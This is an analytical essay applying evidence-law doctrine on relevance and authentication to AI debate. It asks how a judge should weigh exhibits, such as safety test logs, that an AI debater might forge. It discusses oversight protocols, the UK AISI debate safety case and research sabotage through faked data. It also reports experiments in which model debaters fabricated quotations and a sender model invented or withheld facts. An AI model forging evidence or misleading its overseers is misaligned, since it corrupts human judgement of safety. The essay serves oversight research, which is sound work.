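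In Friedman's example, Blanca is charged with mixing newspapers with her trash, and the prosecution must show that she knew this was illegal. In the previous two weeks, a local paper had put the ban on its front page and a local television station had covered it. Given her habits, there is a 40% chance that she read the story and a 40% chance that she saw the broadcast. Neither chance reaches 50%, so a strict reading of Rule 104(b) excludes both items. But if the two chances are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that she missed both, and therefore a 64% chance that she learned of the ban from at least one of them.

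Schwartz anticipated this and would admit such items as a group if the possibilities are specified and together pass the threshold. Johnson replies that courts assess relevance one item at a time, and that the problem is much wider than Schwartz allows. Suppose the two chances are only 25% each, or about 44% combined. A neighbour then testifies that Blanca looked around carefully before she used the bin, as if checking that nobody was watching. The jury now has a reason to think that she somehow knew about the ban, and evidence of how she could have found out may then persuade it. The list of possibilities also need not be complete. Blanca might have heard about the ban from a friend, but evidence that she reads the paper would still raise the chance that she knew.

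Any gap in a party's story can produce the same situation. Johnson cites Paul Rothstein's example of a husband sued over the death of his wife, who has disappeared. The plaintiff has evidence of motive but no body, and some jurors doubt the husband could have disposed of one. The plaintiff then shows that a factory in his neighbourhood sells meat grinders large enough for whole cattle. Nobody can say he probably used one, but the possibility that he did properly weakens the jurors' doubt.

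Schwartz's remaining argument is the ban on speculation. Johnson answers that the rules mostly restrict speculation by witnesses, and that jurors may draw reasonable inferences from what might have happened. Calling all such inferences speculative assumes what Schwartz needs to prove.

Johnson admits that when a claim could be true in several ways, making one of them more likely does not always make the claim more likely. If someone draws a card and says it is a queen, the queen of hearts becomes more likely, but the chance that the card is a heart is still one in four. Some evidence may also deserve no weight unless its predicate is probably true. Johnson replies that trial judges could not reliably tell that kind of evidence from the rest, so they need one undemanding test for all of it.

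The objection succeeds against a general rule that every predicate must be probable, but it is weaker when one debater supplies all the exhibits. Suppose a debater offers logs from two laboratories, each with a 40% chance of being genuine. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one log is genuine is 64%, and a judge who rejected each log separately would lose useful evidence. But a debater willing to forge one log would probably forge the other, and if the logs are either both genuine or both forged, that chance is only 40%. Blanca's newspaper and television station, by contrast, were separate sources with no stake in her conviction. A debate judge should therefore ask whether doubtful exhibits come from independent sources before letting them support one another.

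### What a modest claim commits a debater to

The same dispute affects how much a proponent must show under Rule 901(a). Johnson distinguishes two readings of the rule. The prescriptive reading assumes conditional relevance, because it requires the proponent to support every fact on which the exhibit's relevance depends. The descriptive reading avoids that assumption by requiring the proponent to support only its own claim about the exhibit.

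Johnson's main test case is *People v. Walker* (2018), the California trial of Deonte Walker, who was accused of shooting Joshua Brown. Brown had eight bullet wounds, and police found eight nine-millimetre shell casings at the scene but never found the gun. On Walker's phone they found four pictures of handguns, one of which showed him holding what appeared to be a nine-millimetre Tec-9. The trial judge admitted the pictures because they came from Walker's phone and showed guns of a kind that could have killed Brown.

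On the prescriptive reading, the judge should have excluded the pictures. If none of the pictured guns killed Brown, the pictures suggest only that Walker was the sort of person who carried guns, an inference about character that the rules forbid. Their relevance therefore seems to depend on one of the guns being the murder weapon, which the prosecution could not show was probable. Yet courts regularly admit such pictures, and Johnson thinks they are right to. The killer must have had *some* suitable gun, most people do not have ready access to one, and the pictures suggested that Walker did. *Walker* is a disjunction case, in which the murder weapon was either one of the pictured guns or another that nobody photographed.

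The prescriptive reading also goes too far with documents. A certificate of a driver's blood alcohol level is useless if the figure is wrong, but courts do not make the prosecution prove the figure right before the jury sees the certificate. In *Zenith Radio* (1980), an antitrust case against Japanese television manufacturers, the trial judge, Edward Becker, made the same distinction. To authenticate diaries kept by company officers, the plaintiffs had to show that the officers wrote them. Whether the diaries described meetings accurately was a separate question.

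The descriptive reading lets the proponent choose what to claim an item is. In another of Johnson's examples, a robber takes a blue nylon wallet, and a police officer finds one like it in a dumpster behind the defendant's apartment building. The prosecution can use the victim's testimony to present it as the stolen wallet, or the officer's testimony to present it as the wallet from the dumpster, and has to support only the claim it makes. But it must say what the wallet is, so if the victim says only that it "might be" the stolen one, that does not authenticate it.

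On the descriptive reading, a forger who claims only that the safety test log is a file from the test server could support this by putting the file there and then retrieving it. On the prescriptive reading, the debater would have to support every fact the log's value depends on: that the test took place, that it covered this version of the component, and, if the reading is applied fully, that the result was correct. An honest debater could rarely do all this for a test that someone else ran months ago. The judge would also have to decide whether the log was reliable before considering it.

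Johnson has two answers to the worry that proponents will claim too little. The first is that their evidence might then be excluded as irrelevant. This fits badly with the rest of the argument, because Johnson also holds that evidence is relevant if it might be genuine. A file from the test server that contains the word "passed" might record a real test, so it is relevant however little the debater says about it.

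The second answer works better. When an exhibit includes a description of itself, as a signed letter does, Johnson would sometimes let the court treat that description as the proponent's own claim, at least if the proponent does not disown it. A debater that offered a log headed "Safety test, version 4" would then have to support that heading.

A debate could go further and require the debater to state what each exhibit is, then limit provisional trust to that statement. If the debater claims only that the log is a file from the test server, the judge would suppose that it came from the server, but not that anyone ran a test, and would ask how much this alone shows about safety. The debater could still make a modest claim, but the exhibit would then support its case less.

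Johnson concludes that Rule 901 is about reliability, not relevance. "Reliability" here means that there is enough support for what the proponent says about the exhibit, which is closer to genuineness than to the accuracy of a test program. Johnson also accepts that a workable set of evidence rules could omit such thresholds and let doubts about genuineness count only when the court assesses how much the evidence proves. A separate threshold is therefore a choice made by the designers of a court or a debate, not a requirement of probability theory.

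### The proposed rewrite of Rule 104

When relevance "depends on whether a fact exists", Rule 104(b) now requires proof "sufficient to support a finding that the fact does exist". Furman reports that the committee proposes to delete this sentence and instead require the party offering the evidence to show that the fact-finder "could reasonably find that the requirements of Rule 401 have been met". The judge could consider the evidence itself, other evidence, and "common knowledge and experience", and could still admit evidence on the condition that further proof comes later. A companion change would add the preponderance standard for preliminary facts to the text of Rule 104(a), unless another rule provides otherwise.

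The committee adopted Allen's argument that nearly all relevance is conditional and quoted Allen in its explanatory note. It also gave practical reasons. Some courts had mistakenly treated other requirements for admission, which call for the preponderance standard, as "conditions" that need to meet only the lower sufficiency standard. Lawyers were spending time and money on conditional-relevance disputes that were hardly worth having. The present text also sets the sufficiency standard for conditional relevance but sets no standard for other relevance. Read literally, Rule 104(a) fills that gap with the preponderance standard, which would make ordinary relevance harder to establish than conditional relevance.

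The word "proof" also caused trouble, because a trial judge often needs no proof to see that evidence is relevant. In an armed robbery trial, evidence that the defendant was carrying a gun is obviously relevant.

Several members had doubts. The member who had seen no problem with the present rule called the amendment a fix in search of a problem. Another feared that it would seem to define relevance slightly differently from Rule 401 and so add to the confusion. The Justice Department's representative worried about having two standards side by side, and suggested that Rule 104(a) set a general preponderance standard with an exception for relevance. The committee changed some of the wording in response. On May 7, 2026, it voted unanimously to recommend both amendments for publication.

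The proposed deletion is open for public comment from August 14, 2026 to February 15, 2027, so the existing rule remains in force. The proposal may not be adopted. The committee published another draft, on AI-generated evidence, in August 2025, but held it back for further study after mixed comments. Berman, a practising lawyer who is fond of the present rule, nevertheless expects conditional relevance to disappear soon from the federal rules. State courts have their own rules, and Berman points out that Maryland's closely resembles the current federal one.

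### What would change for genuineness

The rewrite would not change the basic test for exhibits. Rule 901(a) has its own sufficiency standard, and the committee's note lists it among the rules that set a lower standard than Rule 104(a). The separate draft rule on suspected AI fabrications, which the committee is still studying, would do more to change how courts test genuineness.

However, the rewrite would weaken the prescriptive reading of Rule 901(a). That reading uses Rule 104(b) to work out which facts the proponent must support, and the rewrite would remove the sentence it relies on. Courts could continue as before, because the drafters' old note to Rule 901 would still describe authentication as a form of conditional relevance, but the descriptive reading would fit the new text better.

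For evidence other than exhibits, the change could be larger than the committee suggests. Furman presents the new standard as the same as the old one. Both ask what a jury could reasonably find, but they differ in what that finding must be. Under the present text, a jury must be able to find that Blanca probably read the story in her newspaper. Under the new text, it would only have to be able to find that the story makes her knowledge of the ban more probable, and a 40% chance that she read it is enough for that. Similarly, the testimony about the televisions in *Huddleston* could be relevant even if no jury could find that they were probably stolen. The trial judge would then have to rely on Rule 403, which allows exclusion for unfair prejudice, to keep such weak evidence out. The committee says most courts are already this permissive about relevance, in which case little would change in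 practice.

A judge can still decide relevance and genuineness in two stages, and the critics' view separates them more cleanly. On the orthodox view, genuineness was part of relevance, so the judge could not settle relevance without considering genuineness. If the critics are right, the judge can decide relevance just by provisionally trusting the debater's description of the log. Whether the debater has given enough support for that description is a second question, with its own threshold.

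That threshold needs its own justification, which affects how high it should be. If the aim is to bring out better evidence, as Nance proposed, the threshold should depend on what the debater could have supplied. The committee defends a low threshold because, it argues, jurors can judge such facts as well as a trial judge can, with little risk of being misled. Its draft rule on AI fabrications rests on nearly the opposite premise, that jurors find these fakes increasingly hard to detect. A debate judge who cannot recognise a forged log is in the same position as those jurors, and needs either a higher threshold or someone else to check the evidence.

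The judge can ask about relevance and genuineness separately, but needs both answers to decide how much weight to give the log. A log that would settle the debate if it were genuine does not settle it when it has only a one-in-ten chance of being genuine, even if the judge asks about relevance first.

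## How far should an exhibit that may be fake move a judge?

A log showing that a component passed a safety test should raise the judge's confidence that the component is safe, but by less if the debater might have forged the log. How much less depends mostly on how often a debater without a genuine log would show a convincing fake. If the judge knew that rate, it could calculate the reduction exactly. Economists have studied what makes the rate rise or fall, but the theorists who proved guarantees for AI debate have mostly set the problem aside.

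### The likelihood ratio of a log

The *likelihood ratio* of an exhibit is the probability that the judge would see it if a claim is true, divided by the probability that the judge would see it if the claim is false. The judge multiplies its earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get its new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

For the claim that the component is safe, the ratio depends on three numbers:

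- *a* is the chance that a genuine passing log exists if the component is safe.
- *b* is the chance that one exists if the component is unsafe. It is above zero because tests miss some defects.
- *f* is the chance that a debater without a genuine log shows a fake that the judge cannot tell from a real one.

Suppose that a debater who has a genuine log always shows it. If the component is safe, the judge can see a log in two ways. Either a genuine one exists, which has probability *a*, or none exists and the debater forges one, which has probability (1 − *a*)*f*. The same reasoning applies to an unsafe component, with *b* in place of *a*. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

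(*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*) / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table below assumes *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.05, and a judge who initially thinks the component is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. These values are illustrative.

| Forgery rate *f* | Likelihood ratio | Chance the component is safe | Chance the log is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 60% |
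| 1 | 1 | 50% | 43% |

A judge using provisional trust assumes for the moment that the log is genuine, so it calculates the top row. That row shows the most the log could change the judge's view. If *a* and *b* were equal, the ratio would be 1 at any forgery rate, and the judge could set the log aside without finding out who wrote it.

Forgery also limits how much any exhibit can prove. The top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least *f*, so the ratio is at most 1/*f*. Suppose *f* is 0.1. Replacing the test with one that every safe component passes and every unsafe one fails would raise the ratio only from 5.7 to 10. Keeping the imperfect test and ending forgery would raise it to 16.

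The formula uses one forgery rate for safe and unsafe components, which may be wrong. Suppose debaters never forge logs for safe components but always do for unsafe ones that lack a genuine log. Then every unsafe component has a passing log, but only 80% of safe ones do. The ratio is 0.8, so a passing log should lower the judge's confidence that the component is safe from 50% to 44%.

### Why "probably genuine" is not enough

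In a hypothetical set of 2,000 debates with *f* at 0.5, half are about safe components. The 1,000 safe components produce 800 genuine logs and 100 fakes. The 1,000 unsafe ones produce 50 genuine logs and 475 fakes. The judge sees 1,425 logs, of which 850 (60%) are genuine and 900 (63%) concern safe components.

Each of these logs is more likely than not genuine, so it would pass a preponderance test, and the judge can reasonably admit it. But a judge who then treats the log as genuine will be 94% confident that the component is safe, when only 63% of the components in such debates are. That is 31 percentage points too high, whereas a judge who ignored the log and stayed at 50% would be only 13 points too low. When *f* is 0.1, believing the log is the smaller error, at 9 points too high compared with 35 points too low for ignoring it.

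The correct figure is only 63% because a fake log is evidence that the component is unsafe. Only 100 of the 575 fakes concern safe components, so a judge who knew that a log was fake should put the chance of safety at about 17%. The 63% is the average of 94% and 17%, weighted by the chance that the log is genuine. A stricter threshold reduces the error but doesn't remove it, since a log that is 90% likely to be genuine supports a confidence of 86%, not 94%. The judge therefore has to account for its doubt about genuineness in the final weighing, as Friedman proposed for conditional evidence in general.

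The forgery rate also depends on how the judge treats exhibits. When a debater shows no log, the chance that the component is safe is again about 17%, since most components without a log are unsafe. Forging one raises the judge's estimate to 63%. Even if *f* rises to 0.9, a judge who adjusts correctly still puts the chance at 52% after seeing a log, so forging a log still helps the debater more than showing none. Training that rewards winning would push *f* up, and with each increase a genuine log would raise the judge's estimate less.

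Catching some fakes does not necessarily deter forgery. A judge who discovers a forgery and reasons correctly goes to 17%, the same confidence as if the debater had stayed silent, so the debater loses nothing by trying. Deterring forgery requires a further penalty. Suppose a debater caught forging loses outright, and otherwise wins with a probability equal to the judge's confidence. If the judge fully trusts any log it hasn't caught as fake, forging stops improving the debater's chance of winning only when the judge catches more than about 82% of fakes.

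### When debaters can withhold evidence but not forge it

Economists have modelled both ends of this range, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes them as extremes of a continuum. The extremes are *verifiable disclosure*, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie, and *cheap talk*, in which it can say anything without direct loss to itself.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that includes the true one, a definition introduced by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. If a component scored 8 out of 10 on a test, its defender can show that it scored "at least 6" but not that it scored "at least 9".

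*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies this idea to a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which forces the salesman to disclose what he knows. Suppose a component's score can be any whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the judge knows that the debater has the result. If every debater stayed silent, the judge would assume the average, 5.5, so debaters with scores of 6 or more would do better to show them. The judge would then assume an average of 3 for those who stayed silent, so debaters with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The assumed average falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only a debater with the lowest score has no reason to show it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

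The argument depends on the judge knowing that the debater has a result to show. In the log example, a fifth of safe components have no log, so even without forgery, a debater who shows no log might be defending a safe component. The argument also fails if a debater hides failed runs that the judge does not know about.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between parties helps a judge. A judge who understands the parties' motives and knows what evidence to expect may not need competition, because one party's silence can be enough to reach the right conclusion. A less sophisticated judge can benefit from competition if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whatever the truth is, one of them gains by showing it. The hope behind AI debate is similar, but the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model cannot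 forge evidence. A debater facing a forged log may have no genuine exhibit that refutes it.

A ban on forgery can also help the party it restrains. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* notes that verifiability may help or hurt the sender, depending on what the parties want. In the log example, the ban helps a debater with a genuine log, who can bring the judge's confidence to 94% when nobody forges logs but only to 50% when everyone without a log forges one.

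### When forging is free

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gave the standard analysis of cheap talk, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the true value. An adviser who wants a slightly bigger budget than the client does might credibly say that costs will be "high", but the client would not believe an exact figure.

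If their interests are exactly opposed, even this much communication fails. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, neither side then does better in any equilibrium than it would under *babbling*, in which the messages carry no information.

Debaters' interests are exactly opposed to each other's but not to the judge's, since a debater with the right answer benefits when the judge finds it. But when only two verdicts are possible, the judge still learns nothing from a single debater's claims if they are as easy to make when false as when true. Suppose showing a passing log made the judge more likely to choose "safe". A debater assigned to argue for "safe" benefits from that verdict whether or not it is true, so it would show such a log, real or fake, in every debate. Seeing one would then give the judge no information. The bottom row of the table, where *f* is 1, shows this case.

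### When forging has a cost

Real forgery usually falls between these extremes, because a convincing fake takes effort and carries some risk. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, modelled this with two parties who disagree about a number, such as the damages one owes the other. Both know the true number, but the claimant wants the arbiter to choose a high one and the defendant a low one. Each can distort its evidence, at a cost equal to half the square of the distortion.

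If the arbiter hears only the claimant, the claimant overstates the figure by 1, the point at which exaggerating slightly more would cost as much as it gained. The arbiter knows this, subtracts 1 and reaches the right answer. The claimant has to keep exaggerating, because the arbiter would subtract 1 from an honest figure too. Emons and Fluet point out that the claimant would exaggerate just as much if the arbiter took the claim at face value.

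When the arbiter hears both sides and averages their reports, each report has half as much influence, so each party distorts by only 0.5. The total cost of the distortions falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but both parties now pay the fixed cost of presenting a case.

Two other procedures reduce exaggeration further. The arbiter can commit to ignoring the reports some of the time, which makes exaggeration less profitable, but it then has to guess in those cases. Or the parties can report in turn, with the second able to answer the first. Both parties then tell the truth in one equilibrium, because the second would meet any exaggeration with an opposite one. But the equilibrium in which both exaggerate also remains, and Emons and Fluet admit that it is unclear why the parties would settle on the truthful one.

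The model is encouraging for debate, but three of its assumptions are doubtful there. The first is that the arbiter knows the cost of falsification, and so how much to subtract. If the cost were half as high, a lone claimant would exaggerate twice as much, and an arbiter who still subtracted 1 would subtract too little. The second is that the opponent knows the truth, whereas an AI debater may be unable to tell whether the other side's log is genuine. The third is that the parties distort a number, which the arbiter can correct. The arbiter can't make the same correction to a log that reads "passed", because a forged pass looks the same as a real one.

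Other models give mixed support for relying on competition. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that, under some conditions, parties encourage each other to reveal more when falsifying or concealing evidence is costly. When disclosing genuine evidence is costly, each party reveals less because it expects the others to reveal more, and adding parties can leave the decision-maker worse off. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* similarly finds that parties who bear a cost to report typically don't reveal everything, and that the decision-maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting. Requiring debaters to document every exhibit would therefore make both forgery and honest disclosure harder.

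If checks rarely catch lies, a forger may have little to lose. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) calls this *weakly verified disclosure* and treats it as a slight change to cheap talk. This term may best describe a debate in which a judge looks over a log and finds nothing odd.

### Whether language models behave as the theory predicts

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models in a game that mixes these conditions. One model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them to another model, the receiver. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver has a limited number of checks, and each one lowers its payoff. The receiver then estimates all the facts. The sender gains if the receiver overestimates some of them, and is penalized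 if a check contradicts what it said.

The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver saw the true value of everything the sender chose to mention, the sender mostly stopped inventing but left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it saw these true values, less accurate in the mixed game and least accurate without checks.

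These results follow the theory closely, though they come from a single pair of models. The omissions suggest that unravelling was incomplete, since a sender has no reason to hide bad facts from a receiver that assumes the worst about anything left out. As claims became less credible, the receiver doubted more of the sender's true statements, so the possibility of lying would hurt honest senders too.

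The forgery rate can differ greatly between models under the same rules. In the main tournament, Mahmud and colleagues scored how far each sender's claims about checkable facts departed from the truth, weighting important facts more heavily. In the smaller game, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.20, GPT-5 mini 0.04 and GPT-4.1 mini zero. A judge that estimated *f* from one model's record could therefore be badly wrong about another model's.

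### What the debate theorems assume

The mathematical work on debate treats outside facts differently. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let debaters lie about an oracle's answers, because the judge can query the oracle too.

This also works when answers vary. In one of their examples, a debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, excludes one as clearly flawed, and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent objects, the question goes to raters, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

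The number of answers needed depends on *K*, which limits how much small errors in the oracle's answers can change the final result. Averaging has a low *K* because errors in a few answers barely change an average. Checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even has a high *K* because a single wrong answer reverses the result. The proof uses loose constants, and even with *K* at 1 it requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. With a log of last week's test, the judge has only one answer, and it is reported by the debater.

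*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses arguments whose errors neither debater can locate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Human judgement settles the last round.

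This would suit doubtful exhibits in one way, because an opponent could give a log a 60% chance of being genuine without having to show which part was forged. But the debate still has to end in something a human can judge. In one of the paper's examples, two debaters disagree about a change to some software, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the live system runs. A human judge with access to the live system can quickly check that, but one who has only a debater's copy of the version file still has to decide whether the copy is genuine.

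The model's definition of a correct answer makes this a deeper problem. The correct answer is "yes" if some proof passes every check, including those that rely on human judgement. Under this definition, a forged log is a valid step if human judges would accept it as one. The debate can therefore reach a false conclusion about the component even when the theorem holds.

### How many fakes an argument can survive

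Prover-estimator debate requires the prover to find a *stable* argument, meaning one where small errors in the smaller claims do not greatly affect the conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity to such errors. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

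Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug report that it works, and the debaters agree to go by the majority. For this argument, ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being fake, the chance that fakes have changed the majority is at most 4%. If each study has a 25% chance of being fake, the limit is 100%, which is no help. An argument that rests on one log has a ρ of only 1, but its conclusion is still as doubtful as the log.

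The definition allows errors to occur together, so the 4% limit holds even if one forger made all the fakes. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which a debater's opponent can either dispute one of the smaller claims in an argument or win by showing that the whole argument is too sensitive to errors in them. Suppose a debater argues that most papers support its view. If it claims 50 of 99, the opponent can object that one bad paper would reverse the majority. If it claims two-thirds, the opponent can pick one of the supporting papers at random and check it. For the majority claim to be false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely counted as support. That is at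 least a quarter of the claimed supporters, so a random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one.

A debater could use the same rule against a case that depends on a few doubtful exhibits. But finding a fake helps only if someone can show that it is fake, and in this protocol too, a human judges the final claim directly. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions, and they prove that no protocol with only this kind of access can do substantially better than theirs. Further progress would need more assumptions about how human judgement works. For exhibits, an obvious one to add would be about when people accept forgeries.

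### What counts as good human input

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does AI research in a sealed datacentre for, say, 12 hours and then sends out a report resembling a research paper.

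One of the sketch's main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates put to them. The team expects random errors to cancel out over training, but systematic errors do not. Developers would therefore have to show that systematic errors stay within some limit, both for human judges and for the AI model that imitates them during training. The team suggests trial debates on questions with known answers, but warns that the results may not carry over to other questions and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. It expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

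Convincing forgeries cause systematic errors because they all push the judge toward the forger's side. In the log example with *f* at 0.5, a judge who trusts every log is overconfident by 31 points on average, and more debates of the same kind would not reduce that average.

UK AISI lists faked experimental data among the ways an agent could sabotage research. Its main defence is to have a version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and to use the paper only if it survives every debate. Repetition helps if different debates expose different flaws, but much less if every judge sees the same forged results and nobody can compare them with the original records. The plan also resets the datacentre after each run, to prevent sabotage that builds up over several runs. Unless the developers copy the raw experiment logs first, the reset would destroy the best evidence of whether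 the data were real.

The team also suggests letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. An honest debater might use such a rule to keep out an exhibit the judge cannot check, but a dishonest one could use it to keep out a genuine log. A judge who cannot tell real logs from fakes would have trouble knowing which objection to uphold.

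## How have debate experiments kept debaters from faking evidence?

In the best-known debate experiments, either the game let debaters show only genuine evidence, or software told the judge which quotations were real. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how often debaters would forge evidence. This was a reasonable way to begin, because the researchers first wanted to know whether argument helps a judge at all. But their judges had evidence they could rely on, and a judge facing a possible forgery might do much worse.

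*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that debate helped judges on a realistic task. The table compares its experiment with one earlier and three later ones. Most of them use consultancy as the main baseline, where an adviser argues for the right answer half the time.

| Experiment | Judges | Who guaranteed the evidence | Accuracy after debate | Baselines |
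|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues (2018): handwritten digits | An image classifier | The game, which showed true pixels | 88.9% with six pixels | 59.4% with six random pixels |
| Michael and colleagues: questions about a hidden story | People | The debating platform, which certified quotations | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues: questions about a hidden story | People; GPT-4-Turbo | Software that marked quotations as verified or unverified | 88%; 76% | 78%; 54% after consultancy. 60%; 48% with no help |
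| Kenton and colleagues: three tasks with a hidden text | Four models | Similar software | Above both baselines for three of the four judges | Consultancy; answering without the text |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: claims about COVID-19 | People | The debaters, who tagged their own evidence | 70.1% | 63.2% before the debate; 60.0% after consultancy |

### Pixels that cannot lie

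Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from only four or six pixels of its image, then used it as the judge in a debate. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change them. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

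Even with six pixels, the judge misclassified about one image in nine. Every pixel in those games was genuine, so the errors came from the debaters' choice of pixels and the judge's limits.

The guarantee worked because the game software had the image and could copy each pixel from it. A debate about a test log usually has no such original to copy from.

### Certified quotations from a hidden story

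Michael and colleagues used a short story in place of the image. Their questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of reading comprehension questions about long texts. They kept questions that people answered correctly after reading the story at leisure but that most got wrong after 45 seconds with it. Two debaters read the story and defended different answers to a judge who never saw it. The stories were old science fiction, so general knowledge was little help. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%.

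The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The platform highlighted the quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word, and listed them in the order they appeared in the story. Outside the quotations, debaters could say whatever they liked about the plot. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote about 1.8% of a story in each round.

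Judges did better after debates than after consultancies, even though debates were 68% as long and used 61% as much quoted text. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. More importantly for forged evidence, the platform certified consultants' quotations as well as debaters', so the ten-point difference measures how much an opponent helps when everyone's evidence is genuine. Nobody in this experiment had to expose a fake, which is a different task.

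Even with genuine evidence, judges did no better after debate than after consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing, or at deceiving, for an opponent to make a difference.

### Marking a quotation instead of removing it

Khan and colleagues drew on the same dataset but used models as debaters, and models misquote. Their quotation checker worked as follows:

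1. The instructions told each debater to put a pair of tags around anything it quoted from the story.
2. The software stripped the punctuation from the quotation and from the story, and put both in lower case.
3. It looked for the quotation in the story as one unbroken string of characters.
4. If it found the string, it replaced the tags with new ones that marked the quotation as verified. If not, the new tags marked the quotation as unverified.
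5. It did nothing to text outside the tags, even if the debater had put that text in quotation marks.

Quotations that failed the check stayed in the transcript. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations, so they were not supposed to trust untagged ones either, even though these carried no warning.

A court would instead keep an unauthenticated document from the jury. Marking a failed quotation rather than excluding it lets the opponent cite it as a reason to doubt the debater who offered it. It also helps when a genuine quotation fails a strict string match because of one miscopied word, since the judge can still see what the debater was trying to quote. The disadvantage is that the judge also sees fabricated quotations.

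Marking also works only if the judge uses the marks, and at first the model judges did not. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing the labels in finished debates without changing the words. In some transcripts they relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified, and in others they removed the tags. With the first version of the judge's instructions, accuracy hardly changed, and the judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

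The researchers then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more fully and to tell the judge to consider them while reasoning. With the new instructions, accuracy was high when they marked quotations from the debater arguing for the wrong answer as unverified, and low when they marked those from the debater arguing for the right one. The judge now discounted quotations marked as unverified, although some model judges still occasionally believed them.

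The second half of that result also shows the risk of relying on a checker. The debater defending the right answer had quoted the story accurately, but the judge discounted the quotations because of a false label. A judge who cannot see the source has little choice but to follow the label, so the checker's errors carry over into the verdict. A debater that could influence the checker could discredit its opponent's genuine evidence as well as pass off its own fakes.

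### Whether marking discouraged fakes

The debaters in this experiment sometimes invented quotations. Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no phrases with the story. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, produced fewer of these than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three models are long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a current model would misquote.

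Debaters under more pressure to win used more verified quotations on average than debaters that wrote a single version of an argument. The pressure came from a selection step. A debater wrote several versions, the checker labelled the quotations in each, and a model that could not see the story then picked the most persuasive version.

This is what one would expect if labels remove the incentive to fake quotations. Each argument could contain at most 150 words, so a quotation that failed verification wasted space and gave the opponent something to attack. The result is weak evidence, though, because the selected arguments may simply have contained more quotations of every kind. They were also selected for persuading a model that could see the labels. Without labels, the same selection might have favoured vivid fabrications.

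### How much verified quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues also compared three versions of their debates, with GPT-4-Turbo as debaters and judge. The debaters could only quote in one version, could only argue, without the quotation system, in another, and could do both in the standard version.

The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to a debater with the wrong answer being able to lie more easily when there are only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. Human judges also seem to have relied on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide.

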